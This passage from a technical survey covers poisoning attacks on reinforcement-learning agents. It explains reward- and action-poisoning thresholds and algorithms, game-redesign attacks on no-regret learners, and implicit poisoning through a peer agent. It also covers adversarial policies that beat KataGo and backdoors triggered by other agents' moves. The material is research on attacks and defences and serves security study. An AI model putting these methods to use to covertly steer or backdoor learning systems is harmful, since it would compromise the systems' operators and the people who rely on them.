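These shares are far smaller than the changes in the example game, but the tasks differ. A backdoor trains the learner on a situation that never appears in the clean data, so no clean records contradict it, whereas the dominance attack has to outweigh thousands of clean records of ordinary play.

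### Unlimited planning and a single attempt

The offline attacker's major advantage is having time to prepare. It can solve a linear program over the entire log or train its own copies of the victim. It can also test its edits by training several algorithms on the poisoned file, then revise them until most of the algorithms fail, before anyone else sees the file.

Once the learner has its copy of the log, the attack's success depends on the attacker's guesses about what other data will be added and how the agents will estimate rewards. Suppose the attacker has made the 2,167 units of changes to the example log, and the operators then add 10,000 honest records, spread in the same way, before training. Action 2 is better for player 2 by 0.1 in the poisoned half of the data but worse by 1/3 in the honest half. Overall it is worse by about 0.12, so player 2 keeps playing action 1. The attacker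 could have prevented this by doubling its changes, but only if it had known how much data would be added. The attack could also fail if the agents used robust estimators instead of plain averages.

The total change an attacker must make also grows with the log. Ten times as many records of the same play require ten times as much change to mislead point-estimate learners, because the attacker has to shift averages over all of them. Liu and Lai's live attacks avoid this proportional growth against no-regret learners, because the attacker has to intervene only when the learners stray from the target, which they do less and less often.

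## Changing rewards and actions while agents learn

An attacker who changes live feedback must choose each change before knowing what the learner will do next. Access to the feedback can be easy to get. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) describes how ordinary users can falsify the feedback to recommendation systems, which treat clicks and purchases as rewards, and to chatbots, which can learn from a user's apparent mood. Its real-world example is Tay, a chatbot that a group of Twitter users quickly taught to make racist and misogynistic remarks.

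How far the attacker gets depends on how much it can change a single reward and on how often it has to step in.

### How large each change must be

Zhang and colleagues study a single agent that uses Q-learning. The agent keeps a table of estimated Q-values. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but with a small probability $\varepsilon$ it picks an action at random. After each step it updates the estimate for the action it took:

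$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\big(r + \delta + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which reduces the weight of a reward for each step of delay. The attacker adds $\delta$ to the true reward $r$ and can choose any $\delta$ between $-\Delta$ and $\Delta$.

If the attacker adds $\Delta$ at every step, the agent's estimates rise in the long run by $\Delta(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots) = \Delta/(1-\gamma)$. No attack can shift them further, up or down. To reverse the ranking of two actions, the attacker can at best raise one by this amount and lower the other by the same amount. If $Q^*$ stands for the true Q-values and $\pi^*$ for the best policy, the attack must therefore fail whenever $\Delta$ is below

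$$\Delta_1 = \frac{1-\gamma}{2}\,\min_s \Big[ Q^*(s,\pi^*(s)) - \max_{a \ne \pi^*(s)} Q^*(s,a) \Big].$$

Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the best action in every state beats the second-best action by 1. Then $\Delta_1$ is $0.1/2 = 0.05$. An attacker that can change each reward by less than 0.05 may delay the agent, but the agent eventually learns its best policy as long as it keeps trying every action in every state and lowers its learning rate at a suitable pace.

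Above a higher threshold, an attack is sure to work. The attacker designs a false Q-table in which the target actions are worth $\Delta/(1+\gamma)$ more than in reality and the other actions are worth that much less. It then works out which rewards would produce this table. Those rewards differ from the real ones by at most $\Delta$, because each has to account for a shift in the action's own value and a discounted shift in the value of the next state. The false table puts the target actions ahead if $\Delta$ exceeds

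$$\Delta_3 = \frac{1+\gamma}{2}\,\max_{s}\, G(s),$$

where the maximum is over the states in which the attacker cares what the agent does. The gap $G(s)$ is how much more the best unwanted action in state $s$ is really worth than the best action that the attacker would accept there, or zero if it is worth no more. With the same discount factor and a gap of 1, $\Delta_3$ is $1.9/2 = 0.95$.

Between 0.05 and 0.95, neither guarantee applies. The range is wide partly because the lower threshold allows for an attacker that can raise all the rewards that follow one action and lower all the rewards that follow the other. In practice, both actions often lead to the same states, and the attacker can't raise and lower the rewards there at the same time.

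Zhang and colleagues calculate the thresholds for a test environment with five positions in a chain and a goal at the right-hand end. Each move gives a reward of −0.1, and reaching the goal gives 1. The attacker wants the agent to walk into the wall whenever it is at the leftmost position. Here $\Delta_1$ is 0.0069 and $\Delta_3$ is 0.132. Attacks also succeeded with changes of at most 0.1, so exceeding $\Delta_3$ is sufficient but not necessary. Both thresholds grow with the gap between actions, so designers can make attacks harder by choosing rewards that make good actions clearly better than bad ones.

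### Fixed and adaptive attacks

The false-table attack stays the same throughout training, because each change it makes depends only on the current state and action. The learner in effect trains in a different but stable environment, which it has to explore without help.

The agent takes a long time to reach the leftmost position on the chain because the target policy sends it right from every other position. It gets there only through a run of random moves to the left. If the agent acts at random 10% of the time, it makes such a move with probability 0.05. Each position added to the chain then multiplies the expected travel time by about 19.

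An adaptive attacker can lead the agent there. The fast adaptive attack that Zhang and colleagues designed reads the learner's Q-table at every step and works as follows:

1. It lists the states in which it wants to control the agent's action, starting with the one farthest from the agent's starting point.
2. It finds the quickest route to the first state on the list.
3. Whenever the agent acts, it changes the reward just enough to put the next action on the route ahead of the alternatives in the agent's table. In the listed state itself, it does the same for the target action.
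4. Once the agent prefers the target action in that state, the attack moves to the next state on the list and leaves the earlier lesson intact.

The order in which the attacker teaches the agent what to do at each position matters. If the attacker first taught the agent to go right from the second position, the agent would turn back each time before reaching the leftmost one.

For $k$ listed states, the expected number of steps at which the agent's table disagrees with the target is at most

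$$\frac{k\,|\mathcal{S}|\,|\mathcal{A}|\,H}{1-\varepsilon} + \frac{|\mathcal{A}|}{1-\varepsilon}\left(\frac{|\mathcal{A}|}{\varepsilon}\right)^{k} D,$$

where $H$ is the longest possible episode and $D$ is the longest time that the quickest route between any two states can take. In grid-like environments $D$ grows at most with the square of the number of states. The whole bound is then polynomial in the number of states if episodes are not too long and $k$ grows no faster than the logarithm of that number. The limit on $k$ is a real restriction. With two actions and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, each further target state multiplies the second term by 20.

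The attacker must also make larger changes. On the five-position chain, the adaptive attack needed changes of up to 1 to work as designed. At that limit, the agent's table disagreed with the target at 30 of 100,000 steps on average, and refining the attack with deep reinforcement learning reduced this to 13. The false-table attack, with changes of up to 0.2, took 9,430 steps. Larger changes helped fixed attacks only slightly. But when the limit was 0.1, adaptive attacks did no better than fixed ones.

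The evidence that fixed attacks need exponential time is weaker than the evidence that adaptive attacks can be fast. The proof gives an exponential upper bound for one fixed attack, which doesn't rule out a faster one. But in the experiments, as the chain grew from 3 to 12 positions, the time taken by the best fixed attack the researchers could find grew roughly exponentially, while the time taken by the adaptive attacks grew linearly.

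### Paying only when a learner strays

A fixed rule can be enough for an attacker that cares more about keeping the total change small than about speed. The clearest argument for this is in *Game Redesign in No-regret Game Playing* (Ma, Wu and Zhu, 2021). Several players repeat a one-step game, and each sees only its own payoff. Before every round, a designer can alter the payoffs, but only changes to the payoffs for the joint action the players choose count toward the total. The designer might be a government that wants people to cooperate or an attacker with its own target.

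The designer follows two rules. It leaves the payoffs for the target joint action unchanged, and it alters the other payoffs until each player's target action is dominant by some margin $g$. Suppose there are $m$ players, payoffs span a range of 1, and each player's regret after $T$ rounds is at most $R(T)$. The cost then follows in three steps:

1. A player loses at least $g$ whenever it leaves its target action, whatever the others do, so it can do this at most $R(T)/g$ times.
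2. At least one of the $m$ players is off target in at most $m R(T)/g$ rounds.
3. The designer changes at most $m$ payoffs in such a round, each by at most 1, and pays nothing in any other round.

The total cost is therefore at most

$$\frac{m^2 R(T)}{g}.$$

If regret grows with the square root of $T$, so does this bound, and the average amount of tampering per round shrinks towards zero. Low regret makes the players good learners, but it also lets an attacker control them with little tampering, because they rarely test the alternatives once the false payoffs have convinced them.

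In the prisoner's dilemma, two prisoners each choose whether to stay silent or confess. Each loses 2 if both stay silent and 4 if both confess. If only one confesses, the confessor loses 1 and the silent prisoner loses 5, so confessing is the dominant strategy. To make both stay silent, the designer changes only the losses when one prisoner confesses alone, so that the confessor loses 2.5 and the silent prisoner loses 1.5.

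Ma and colleagues simulated this and two other games with players who use EXP3.P, a standard no-regret algorithm. In the volunteer's dilemma, the designer wants all three players to volunteer for a task that each would rather leave to someone else. In the tragedy of the commons, two farmers share a pasture, and the designer wants each to graze 10 sheep instead of the 12 they would otherwise choose. The costs are in each game's own units, so they are comparable only within a row.

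| Game | Rounds on target after 10,000 | Rounds on target after 10 million | Cost per round after 10,000 | Cost per round after 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 85% | 99% | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Volunteer's dilemma | 60% | 98% | 0.98 | 0.05 |
| Tragedy of the commons | 41% | 98% | 9.4 | 0.5 |

The pattern fits the theory, but the attacks require a lot of intervention early on, when players are still exploring. Against the farmers, the designer failed in most of the first 10,000 rounds.

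A total can also keep growing while its average per round shrinks. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (2023) considers a mediator who steers players by paying them and has a fixed total budget $B$. The paper constructs players who wait until the money runs out. Their regret never exceeds $2\sqrt{T}$, yet in all except $B^2 + 2B$ rounds they play an equilibrium that the mediator doesn't want. The mediator can succeed if its total budget grows with the number of rounds, and in one-step games it can still keep the average payment small.

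Penalising only departures from the target policy also works on neural networks. Xu and Singh (2023), in *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, consider a single learner and an attacker that knows neither the environment nor the algorithm. The attacker stores the target policy and subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever the learner departs from it. If actions are continuous, such as the force on a joint, the penalty is proportional to the distance from the target action. This is a fixed attack in the sense used here, because the penalty does not depend on what the learner has learned, although the paper calls it an "adaptive target attack".

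Deep learners generally have no proven regret bound, so Xu and Singh assume that an efficient learner spends most of its training close to the best available actions. If the average departure from the target is a small fraction of the greatest possible distance, the total penalty is at most that fraction of $T\Delta$. This bound may be small, but it grows linearly with the length of training, so it is a weaker guarantee than a bound that grows with $\sqrt{T}$.

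### When changing only rewards or only actions fails

In a Markov game, an action affects the next state as well as the reward. Liu and Lai study whether an attacker who knows the whole game can succeed by changing only rewards or only actions. They require the average rewards after the attack to stay between 0 and 1, as in the original game. Without that limit, the attacker could penalize each departure from the target policy by more than an agent could earn in the rest of the episode, but rewards so far outside the normal range would be easy to notice.

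An attacker that changes only actions can swap one existing outcome for another but can't create new ones. Liu and Lai give a one-step game in which two agents always receive the same reward. Each gets 1 if both cooperate, 0.5 if one does and 0.1 if neither does. The attacker wants neither to cooperate, which is the worst outcome for the agents. Because no substitution can make the alternatives worse than 0.1, the attacker has to make not cooperating look better by sometimes replacing it with a more rewarding joint action. It must do this even when both agents choose not to cooperate, so the number of actions it changes grows in proportion to the length of training.

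An attacker that changes only rewards can't alter where actions lead. Another of their games has two steps, and the target action for both agents is to defect at each. Defecting together at the first step gives a reward of 0.2 and leads with probability 0.9 to a state where the target's reward is 0.1, and otherwise to a state where it is 0.9. Any other joint action reverses these probabilities. An agent that follows the target at the first step can therefore expect 0.18 at the second, while one that departs from it can expect 0.82. To offset that difference, the attacker would have to set the first-step reward for departing 0.64 below the target's 0.2, but rewards can't go below 0. It instead has to give the agents extra reward for following the target in almost every episode.

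These failures depend on the target. For each type of attack, Liu and Lai give a condition under which it works and a rule for carrying it out.

A reward-only attack works if the target's rewards are high enough for the attacker to lower them by the penalty it needs. At step $h$ of $H$, every agent's target reward must be at least $\eta + (H-h)\Delta_R$, where $\eta$ is the margin the attacker wants and $\Delta_R$ is the difference between the highest and lowest average rewards anywhere in the game. When all agents comply, the attacker does nothing. Otherwise, it gives each agent that complied its usual target reward and each agent that strayed that reward minus $\eta + (H-h)\Delta_R$. The $(H-h)\Delta_R$ term cancels anything the agent could gain later by reaching a better state. The minimum target reward is hard to meet in long games. With ten steps still to come, average rewards across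 the whole game must differ by less than 0.1.

An action-only attack works if every state has a joint action that is worse than the target for every agent. When any agent deviates from the target, the attacker replaces the joint action with either the target or this worse alternative, and the chance of the worse alternative rises with the number of agents that deviated. With two agents, that chance is 25% if one deviates and 50% if both do. Each agent therefore does better by complying, whatever the other does.

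A mixed attack avoids most of these restrictions. Whenever an agent picks a non-target action, the attacker sends the environment the target action instead and tells the agent that its reward was 0. The agents' choices then no longer affect which state comes next. The attacker needs to know only the target policy. The only other requirement is that this policy gives every agent a positive reward in every state, so that following it always earns more than the 0 for deviating.

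In the bounds below, $R$ is again a limit on each agent's regret, $\Delta_{\min}$ is the smallest amount by which the bad joint action is worse than the target for any agent, and $R_{\min}$ is the smallest average reward any agent gets from the target. The action-only bound also requires differences at earlier steps to outweigh those at later ones.

| Attack | Knowledge needed | Bound on total cost |
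|---|---|---|
| Rewards only | The whole game | $m^2 R/\eta$ |
| Actions only | The whole game | $2m^3 R/\Delta_{\min}$ |
| Mixed | The target policy | $2mR/R_{\min}$ |

All three attacks use fixed rules, and the proofs rely on this. A fixed rule turns the original game into another Markov game, so the agents' regret guarantee still holds and limits how often they stray. The impossibility results also cover only fixed rules, and this restriction matters.

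Liu and Lai tested the attacks on agents that use V-learning, over 10 million episodes of the two-step game. When the target was to defect everywhere, the total manipulation in the mixed attack grew more slowly than the number of steps, while in the other two attacks it grew in proportion to the number of steps. When the target met both conditions, all three attacks were efficient.

### When the attacker has to find its own target

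Liu and Lai's black-box attacker starts without a target policy, so it has to explore first. It replaces every agent's action with one it wants to test and gives every agent a reward of 1, regardless of the action the agent chose. It then runs the mixed attack with the best policy it has found as its target.

The attacker has to decide how long to explore. During $\tau$ episodes of exploration, it loses an amount roughly proportional to $\tau$. The policy it finds then falls short of the best one by about $1/\sqrt{\tau}$ per episode, or $K/\sqrt{\tau}$ over $K$ episodes. The two losses balance when $\tau = K^{2/3}$, which is 10,000 episodes of exploration when $K$ is a million. With this choice, both the attack cost and the attacker's total shortfall against V-learning grow no faster than $K^{2/3}$.

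In a simulation with three robots that collect empty cans, this attack did nearly as well as a mixed attack that had the right target policy from the start, but the robots had only eight joint actions. The bound on the attacker's error grows with the square root of the number of joint actions, and for ten agents with ten actions each, that square root is 100,000. In a large game, the attacker, like the learners, has far too many combinations to try. The attacker also needs complete control of every action and reward during exploration, which is much more than a malicious user of a recommendation system would have.

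### The example game under live attack

The example game shows how live and offline costs compare. The attacker again wants player 1 to choose action 1 and player 2 to choose action 2, and it changes only rewards. The target pays player 1 only 1/3, so the largest margin that keeps rewards at or above 0 is 1/3. Liu and Lai's rule then gives the players these payoffs:

| | Player 2 chooses action 1 | Player 2 chooses action 2 |
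|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 chooses action 1** | 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3, 2/3 |
| **Player 1 chooses action 2** | 0, 1/3 | 0, 2/3 |

The target's payoffs are the real ones, and each player now loses 1/3 by leaving it. With two players and a margin of 1/3, the cost bound $m^2R/\eta$ is 12 times the regret. The figures below assume that each player's regret after $T$ rounds is exactly $\sqrt{T}$. They are illustrations based on the published bounds and do not appear in any of the papers.

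| Rounds played or recorded | Live attack, at most | Offline attack |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,200 | 2,167 |
| 1,000,000 | 12,000 | 216,667 |

A hundredfold increase in data multiplies the live bound by 10 and the offline cost by 100. This difference in growth is more reliable than the individual figures, which depend on the assumptions. For example, actual regret is usually some multiple of $\sqrt{T}$. If that multiple were 2, the live bound for 10,000 rounds would be 2,400, which is above the offline cost.

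The margins differ too, since the offline attack used 0.1. A larger margin requires an offline attacker to make larger changes, because every average has to move further, but it lowers the live bound because the players stray less often. With a margin of 0.1 in both cases, the live bound would be 4,000 for 10,000 rounds and 40,000 for a million. The live attack would then have a clear advantage only in the million-round run.

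However, the general bound is loose for this game. Player 1 already prefers action 1 by 1/3, so the attacker can leave player 1's rewards unchanged, as it does offline. If player 2 strays while player 1 chooses action 1, the attacker lowers player 2's reward by 2/3. If player 1 strays, the attacker changes player 2's reward by 1/3. Each player strays at most $3\sqrt{T}$ times, so the total change in rewards is at most $3\sqrt{T}$, or 300 for 10,000 rounds.

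The false impression can also outlast the attack. Suppose player 2 judges each action by its average reward and has tried action 1 300 times, earning a false 1/3 each time. The attacker then leaves, while player 1 keeps choosing action 1. Player 2 now earns 1 whenever it tries action 1, but it needs another 300 tries before the average reaches the 2/3 that it gets from action 2, which may take a long time if it has nearly stopped exploring.

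### A target that pays nothing

The attacker loses this advantage if it wants both players to choose action 2. That joint action gives each player a reward of 0, the lowest allowed, so the attacker has to raise the reward for the target because it can't push the alternatives any lower. Under a fixed reward-only attack with a margin of 1/3, each player must receive at least 1/3 for complying. The attacker therefore adds at least 2/3 across the two players in every round in which both comply. If they nearly always do, the total is roughly 6,700 over 10,000 rounds and 667,000 over a million. A smaller margin would reduce the total, but it would still grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

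The action-only attack fails here because no joint action is worse than the target. The mixed attack also fails because it gives players a reward of 0 for deviating from the target, the same reward they get for playing it, so they have no reason to comply.

A reward attack that changes over time does better. Ma and colleagues designed one for targets whose payoffs are at the edge of the allowed range. It starts by changing the players' rewards enough to make the target clearly dominant, then gradually reduces both the change and the margin by which the target dominates. This margin has to shrink slowly enough that players who ignored the target would eventually accumulate more regret than their guarantee allows. For players whose regret grows with $\sqrt{T}$, the schedule that minimizes the total change makes the change in round $t$ proportional to $t^{-1/4}$, so by round 10,000 it has fallen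 to a tenth of its original size. The attacker still has to change rewards in every round, but the total change grows only with $T^{3/4}$.

This attack isn't adaptive either, because the attacker can fix the schedule in advance, based on the round number and how fast the players' regret grows. It takes longer to work, since players lose less by straying as the margin shrinks. In simulations of rock-paper-scissors, the attacker wanted one player to choose rock and the other paper, so that the first always loses. With one of the schedules tested, the players chose this pair in 34% of 10,000 rounds and 88% of 10 million. The cost per round fell from 1.7 to 0.40, a much slower decline than in the prisoner's dilemma.

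Payoffs that gradually drift might look suspicious in a game that can only end in a win, a loss or a draw. Ma and colleagues therefore tested a version of the attack that reports only wins and losses, chosen at random with probabilities that produce the intended average payoffs. It worked almost as well.

### A test for resistant environments

For a single learner, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues provide a test that can show in advance whether an environment can be attacked with little tampering. It applies to linear Markov decision processes, in which rewards and transitions are linear in a set of known features. If $\phi(s,a)$ lists the $d$ features of action $a$ in state $s$, the average reward at step $h$ is $\phi(s,a)^\top \theta_h$ for some weight vector $\theta_h$.

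The test looks for false weights $\theta_h^\dagger$ that put the target policy ahead by as much as possible:

$$\epsilon^* = \max_{\epsilon,\,\theta^\dagger} \epsilon$$

$$\text{subject to } Q_h^\dagger(s,\pi^\dagger(s)) \ge Q_h^\dagger(s,a) + \epsilon \quad \text{for every } a \ne \pi^\dagger(s),$$

$$\phi(s,\pi^\dagger(s))^\top \theta_h^\dagger = \phi(s,\pi^\dagger(s))^\top \theta_h, \qquad \|\theta_h^\dagger\|_2 \le \sqrt{d}.$$

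Here $Q^\dagger$ is the Q-value under the false weights. The first two constraints apply at every step, in every state the target policy can reach. The first makes the target better than each alternative by $\epsilon$. The second leaves the target's rewards unchanged, so the attacker makes no changes while the learner follows the target policy. The third keeps the weights within the size the model allows. This is a convex program, so a standard solver can find the optimum efficiently. Like the linear program for offline logs, it finds false rewards that favour the target, but it maximises the margin instead of minimising the total change.

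If $\epsilon^*$ is positive, the attacker can make the target strictly best without changing the target's rewards. Whenever the learner deviates from the target, the attacker gives it rewards based on the false weights. Against any no-regret learner, this attack requires little total change to the rewards. If $\epsilon^*$ is zero or negative, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues call the environment intrinsically robust for that target. The same environment may still be vulnerable to an attacker with a different target.

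A learner can be robust to some attacks because its actions share features. Suppose a learner chooses between a low, a medium and a high dose of a drug and models the reward as a straight-line function of the dose. The medium dose's estimated reward is always halfway between the other two, so no false rewards can make the learner strictly prefer it. An attacker could still easily push the learner towards either extreme.

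A zero gap can also arise because the target action already gives the lowest allowed reward. In the example game, when a player's partner always chooses action 2, the player's reward for the target, also action 2, is 0. If that reward must stay unchanged and all rewards must stay between 0 and 1, false rewards can make action 2 tie with action 1 but can't put it ahead, so the largest possible gap is zero. Yet Ma and colleagues' method, which uses shrinking reward changes, can steer such players while the total change grows more slowly than the number of rounds. The argument that a zero gap means robustness applies only to the reward changes that the program describes, which leave the target's rewards alone. A zero gap is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it may appear, especially if the target's low reward is the cause.

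If every state and action has its own feature and the attacker can change each reward by at most $\Delta$, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues obtain a gap of $2(\Delta - \Delta_3)/(1+\gamma)$, which is positive when $\Delta$ exceeds $\Delta_3$. The test therefore recovers Zhang and colleagues' guarantee that attacks on Q-learning succeed above $\Delta_3$. But $\Delta_3$ can't be the exact boundary between success and failure, because attacks on the five-position chain succeeded below it.

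Most realistic environments aren't linear, so to test the theory on three simulated control tasks, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues trained a neural network to find features that made the tasks approximately linear. The attacker wanted a car to climb the wrong hill, a two-legged robot to run backwards and a pendulum to stay horizontal instead of upright. The researchers trained the network repeatedly, getting different features each time, and used the test to class some of the results as vulnerable and others as robust. For each task, they attacked 100 of each kind for up to 20,000 episodes.

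| Task | Vulnerable: learner adopted the target | Robust: learner didn't adopt the target | Robust: attacker's changes didn't taper off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged robot | 100% | 91% | 94% |
| Car on a hill | 98% | 88% | 92% |
| Pendulum | 97% | 93% | 95% |

The test predicted successful attacks almost perfectly. It was less reliable at identifying robust cases, because the learner adopted the target in 7% to 12% of the cases classed as robust. The test could also put the same task in either class, depending on the features the network happened to learn. The result therefore describes a particular representation of the task, and Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues say it may not hold for the original environment.

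They also describe an attack for when the environment's rewards and transitions are unknown. The attacker first spends about $\sqrt{T}$ episodes steering the learner to the target while estimating what it needs to know, then penalises only departures from it. The total cost grows as $T^{3/4}$, up to logarithmic factors. The proof assumes a particular type of optimistic learner and enough varied data for the estimates. If the procedure finds no attack, one may still exist.

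None of these results on linear environments covers several agents learning at once. An analyst could apply the program to one agent in a Markov game if the others' policies stayed fixed, because that agent would then face an ordinary environment. When the others learn too, the agent's rewards and transitions change with their policies, so a gap computed at one moment may not hold later.

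## Attacks by an agent inside the system

An attacker who controls one participant can change the other agents' rewards and next states just by acting. The attacker needs no access to the log or the feedback channel, and every reward the victim receives is genuine. Control of a participant is often easy to get, since roads, markets and online games let almost anyone take part.

An attacker who acts as an agent inside the system also has less power than one who changes rewards from outside. In the example game, suppose the attacker plays as player 1 and wants player 2 to choose action 2. Action 1 is dominant for player 2, so player 2 will never switch if it compares its actions properly. An outside attacker could make player 2 choose action 2 by changing rewards by a total of at most 300 units over 10,000 rounds.

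The attacker, player 1, can succeed only if player 2 compares its actions badly. For example, player 2 might look only at its own average rewards and try its two actions in a predictable order. Player 1 can then play action 2 whenever it expects player 2 to play action 1, and action 1 whenever it expects player 2 to play action 2. Player 2 gets 1/3 from action 1 and 2/3 from action 2, and wrongly concludes that action 2 is better. A participant could produce a log like the misleading 100-round one in the same way.

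### Steering a learner through its peer

*Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* works out what this kind of attacker can do to a victim that learns a nearly best response to its peer. The attacker controls the peer during training and replaces its default policy $\pi_1^0$ with another policy $\pi_1$. It wants the smallest change that makes the victim learn the target policy $\pi_2^\dagger$:

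$$\min_{\pi_1} \ \mathrm{Cost}(\pi_1, \pi_1^0) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \rho_2(\pi_1, \pi_2^\dagger) - \rho_2(\pi_1, \pi_2) \ge \epsilon .$$

Here $\rho_2$ is the victim's discounted return. The constraint must hold for every deterministic policy $\pi_2$ that differs from the target policy in at least one state the target policy visits. The simplest form of the cost adds up the changes in the peer's action probabilities over all states. A low cost means the peer behaves almost as usual, which makes the attack harder to notice.

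A one-step example in the paper shows how limited the attacker is. The peer plays $a$ or $b$. The victim earns 1 for matching the peer, 0 for playing the other action, and $r$ (between 0 and 1) for doing nothing. By default the peer always plays $a$, so the victim does too. The attacker wants the victim to do nothing.

If the peer plays $a$ with probability $q$, the victim can earn $q$ by playing $a$ or $1-q$ by playing $b$. One of these is always at least 0.5, so the attack is possible only if $r \ge 0.5 + \epsilon$, and the peer has to randomise. For example, if $r = 0.7$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the peer can play $a$ at most 60% of the time, so the smallest successful attack moves 0.4 of probability from $a$ to $b$, a total change of 0.8 across the two actions. If $r$ were 0.4, nothing the peer did would work, whereas an attacker who could set rewards freely would only have to raise $r$ above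 1.

In larger environments, even deciding whether an attack exists is NP-hard, so no efficient method can settle every case unless P equals NP. The main difficulty is that the peer's policy affects both the victim's reward in each state and how often the victim gets there. These effects multiply, so the constraints aren't linear. Wu and colleagues' offline attacker avoids this problem because it changes rewards but not transitions. The number of alternative policies is a lesser obstacle, because if the victim keeps reaching every state, the attacker only has to check alternatives that differ from the target policy in a single state.

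The problem is easy when the peer's actions don't affect transitions and the victim reaches every state. A linear program then finds the peer policy that gives the target its largest guaranteed margin, and the attack is feasible if that margin is at least $\epsilon$. To stay closer to the default policy, the attacker can mix it with this one. In the example, the largest margin is 0.2, which the peer achieves by playing $a$ and $b$ equally often. Following that policy 80% of the time and the default otherwise gives the required 60%.

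The paper also proves that any successful attack costs at least

$$\frac{1-\gamma}{2} \cdot \frac{\|\bar\chi_0\|_\infty}{\|R_2\|_\infty + \gamma \|V^{\pi_1^0,\pi_2^\dagger}\|_\infty},$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The term $\bar\chi_0$ measures how much the victim would gain, with the peer on its default policy, by leaving the target in one state. The denominator contains the largest reward and the largest value of the target policy, because a peer can do more with a small change in behaviour when more is at stake. The bound can be loose. In the one-step example it is 0.15, and the real minimum is 0.8.

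The experiments include a navigation task with nine states. The peer normally moves left every time, and the attacker wants the victim to always move right. In a warehouse task, the victim orders up to nine items at a time and the peer sets the demand. The attacker wants the victim to keep restocking to seven items.

The attacker's search alternates between calculating how often the victim visits each state and improving the peer's policy as if those frequencies were fixed. Each update changes each probability in the policy by at most 0.01. The resulting attacks had a lower cost than hand-written peer policies or attacks found by a search that ignored cost. Much larger steps made the search unreliable, especially in the warehouse, because the visit frequencies changed too much between updates. The attack also became harder when the victim was less precise in finding its best response, and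 when the peer followed the attacker's policy only part of the time.

For tasks too large for tables, the attacker trains the peer as a neural network against a simulated victim, which practices for 5,000 steps in each round before the peer adjusts. In two simulated pushing tasks, the researchers trained five peers for each setting and five new victims against each peer. With enough weight on the attacker's goal, the trained peers brought victims closer to the target than random or hand-written peers did. These results cover only two agents. With more learners, the attacker would have to predict which equilibrium they reach.

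The attacker can poison the victim's learning by playing the adversarial policy while the victim trains online, or while someone records the data that an offline victim will use later. Once the attacker leaves, an online learner that keeps exploring can discover that its peer has gone back to normal, while an offline learner keeps the response it learned to the adversarial policy.

### Exploiting a policy that has stopped learning

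The first attacks that worked through behaviour alone targeted victims that were no longer learning. *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* recounts that Gleave and colleagues introduced adversarial policies in two-player zero-sum games. They trained an opponent to beat a fixed victim, and the victim's performance fell sharply. The opponent can treat a fixed victim as part of the environment, so ordinary single-agent reinforcement learning can be used to search for the victim's weaknesses.

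The best-known case is an attack on KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2022) describes an adversary that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. The adversary wins by tricking KataGo into blunders, even though it doesn't play Go well. Human experts have learned to do the same without a computer's help.

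The adversary learns by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo. When it searches ahead, it uses KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. It can query the network in any position but can't see the weights. The main weakness it found is that KataGo doesn't detect the danger to a ring-shaped group of stones until the opponent can capture it. *Adversarial policies in Go* lists five other strong programs with the same weakness, including Leela Zero and FineArt.

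KataGo's developer began training the program on examples of the attack in December 2022, at first in 0.08% of its practice games and later in a few tenths of a percent. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2025) tested this defence and found that the retrained network never lost to the original adversary. But the adversary, after further training that took 8% as much computation as the defence, won 92% of games with a slight variation on its old strategy.

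They then tried a longer arms race of nine rounds. In each round, the victim played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary, and the adversary then trained against the improved victim. The table gives results for new attacks on the repaired networks. "Search" is the number of positions KataGo examines per move, and 64 is enough for superhuman play.

| Victim | New attack | Search | Attacker's win rate |
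|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Victim gives away stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring-shaped group | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring-shaped group | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ring-shaped group, final adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Ring-shaped group, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | Same separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |

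The repairs helped. The attackers' win rates are mostly below the original 97%, and more search nearly defeated one of the new attacks (last two rows). But each defence worked mainly against the attacks the victim had trained on. Tseng and colleagues also replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, and the resulting program had the same weakness. KataGo's developer, commenting on *Beyond the Board*, confirmed that this attack and the one in the last two rows both rely on ring-shaped groups. The networks had to learn each variant separately, although the variants look much alike to a human player.

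The newest network in these tests dates from May 2024. The KataGo project has continued training since then and added a large new network in April 2026, so the win rates in the table may not apply to its current programs.

A frozen policy makes the same mistake every time, so an attacker who finds one can exploit it until someone replaces the policy. In the nine-round experiment, where the victim could learn between attacks, each new victim soon beat the adversary it trained against in more than 95% of games, but a fresh adversary could still find a way to beat it. Learning from opponents also gives them some control over the training data, so they could steer a Go program that learned from every public game towards a target policy, which they can't do with a frozen program.

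### Backdoors that another agent's moves activate

When agents can see each other, the attacker's own movements can trigger a backdoor. The backdoors described earlier required the attacker to mark an image or an instruction after deployment.

*BehaviorGuard* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026), which is mainly about detecting backdoors, describes two such attacks on competing agents. In BACKDOORL, a particular sequence of the opponent's actions activates the backdoor. In SCAB, the attacker both plants and activates the backdoor through live play. Agents trained in advance interact with the victim using only legal actions, and the attacker doesn't alter any rewards or observations.

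*Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes a backdoor planted in the logged data from which a simulated self-driving car learns offline. The attacker is a data-labelling contractor who can edit the training set but knows nothing about the learning algorithm. The trigger is a manoeuvre by two other cars, which the attacker has to drive once the poisoned car is on the road. The attacker needs no access to the poisoned car's sensors or software at that stage.

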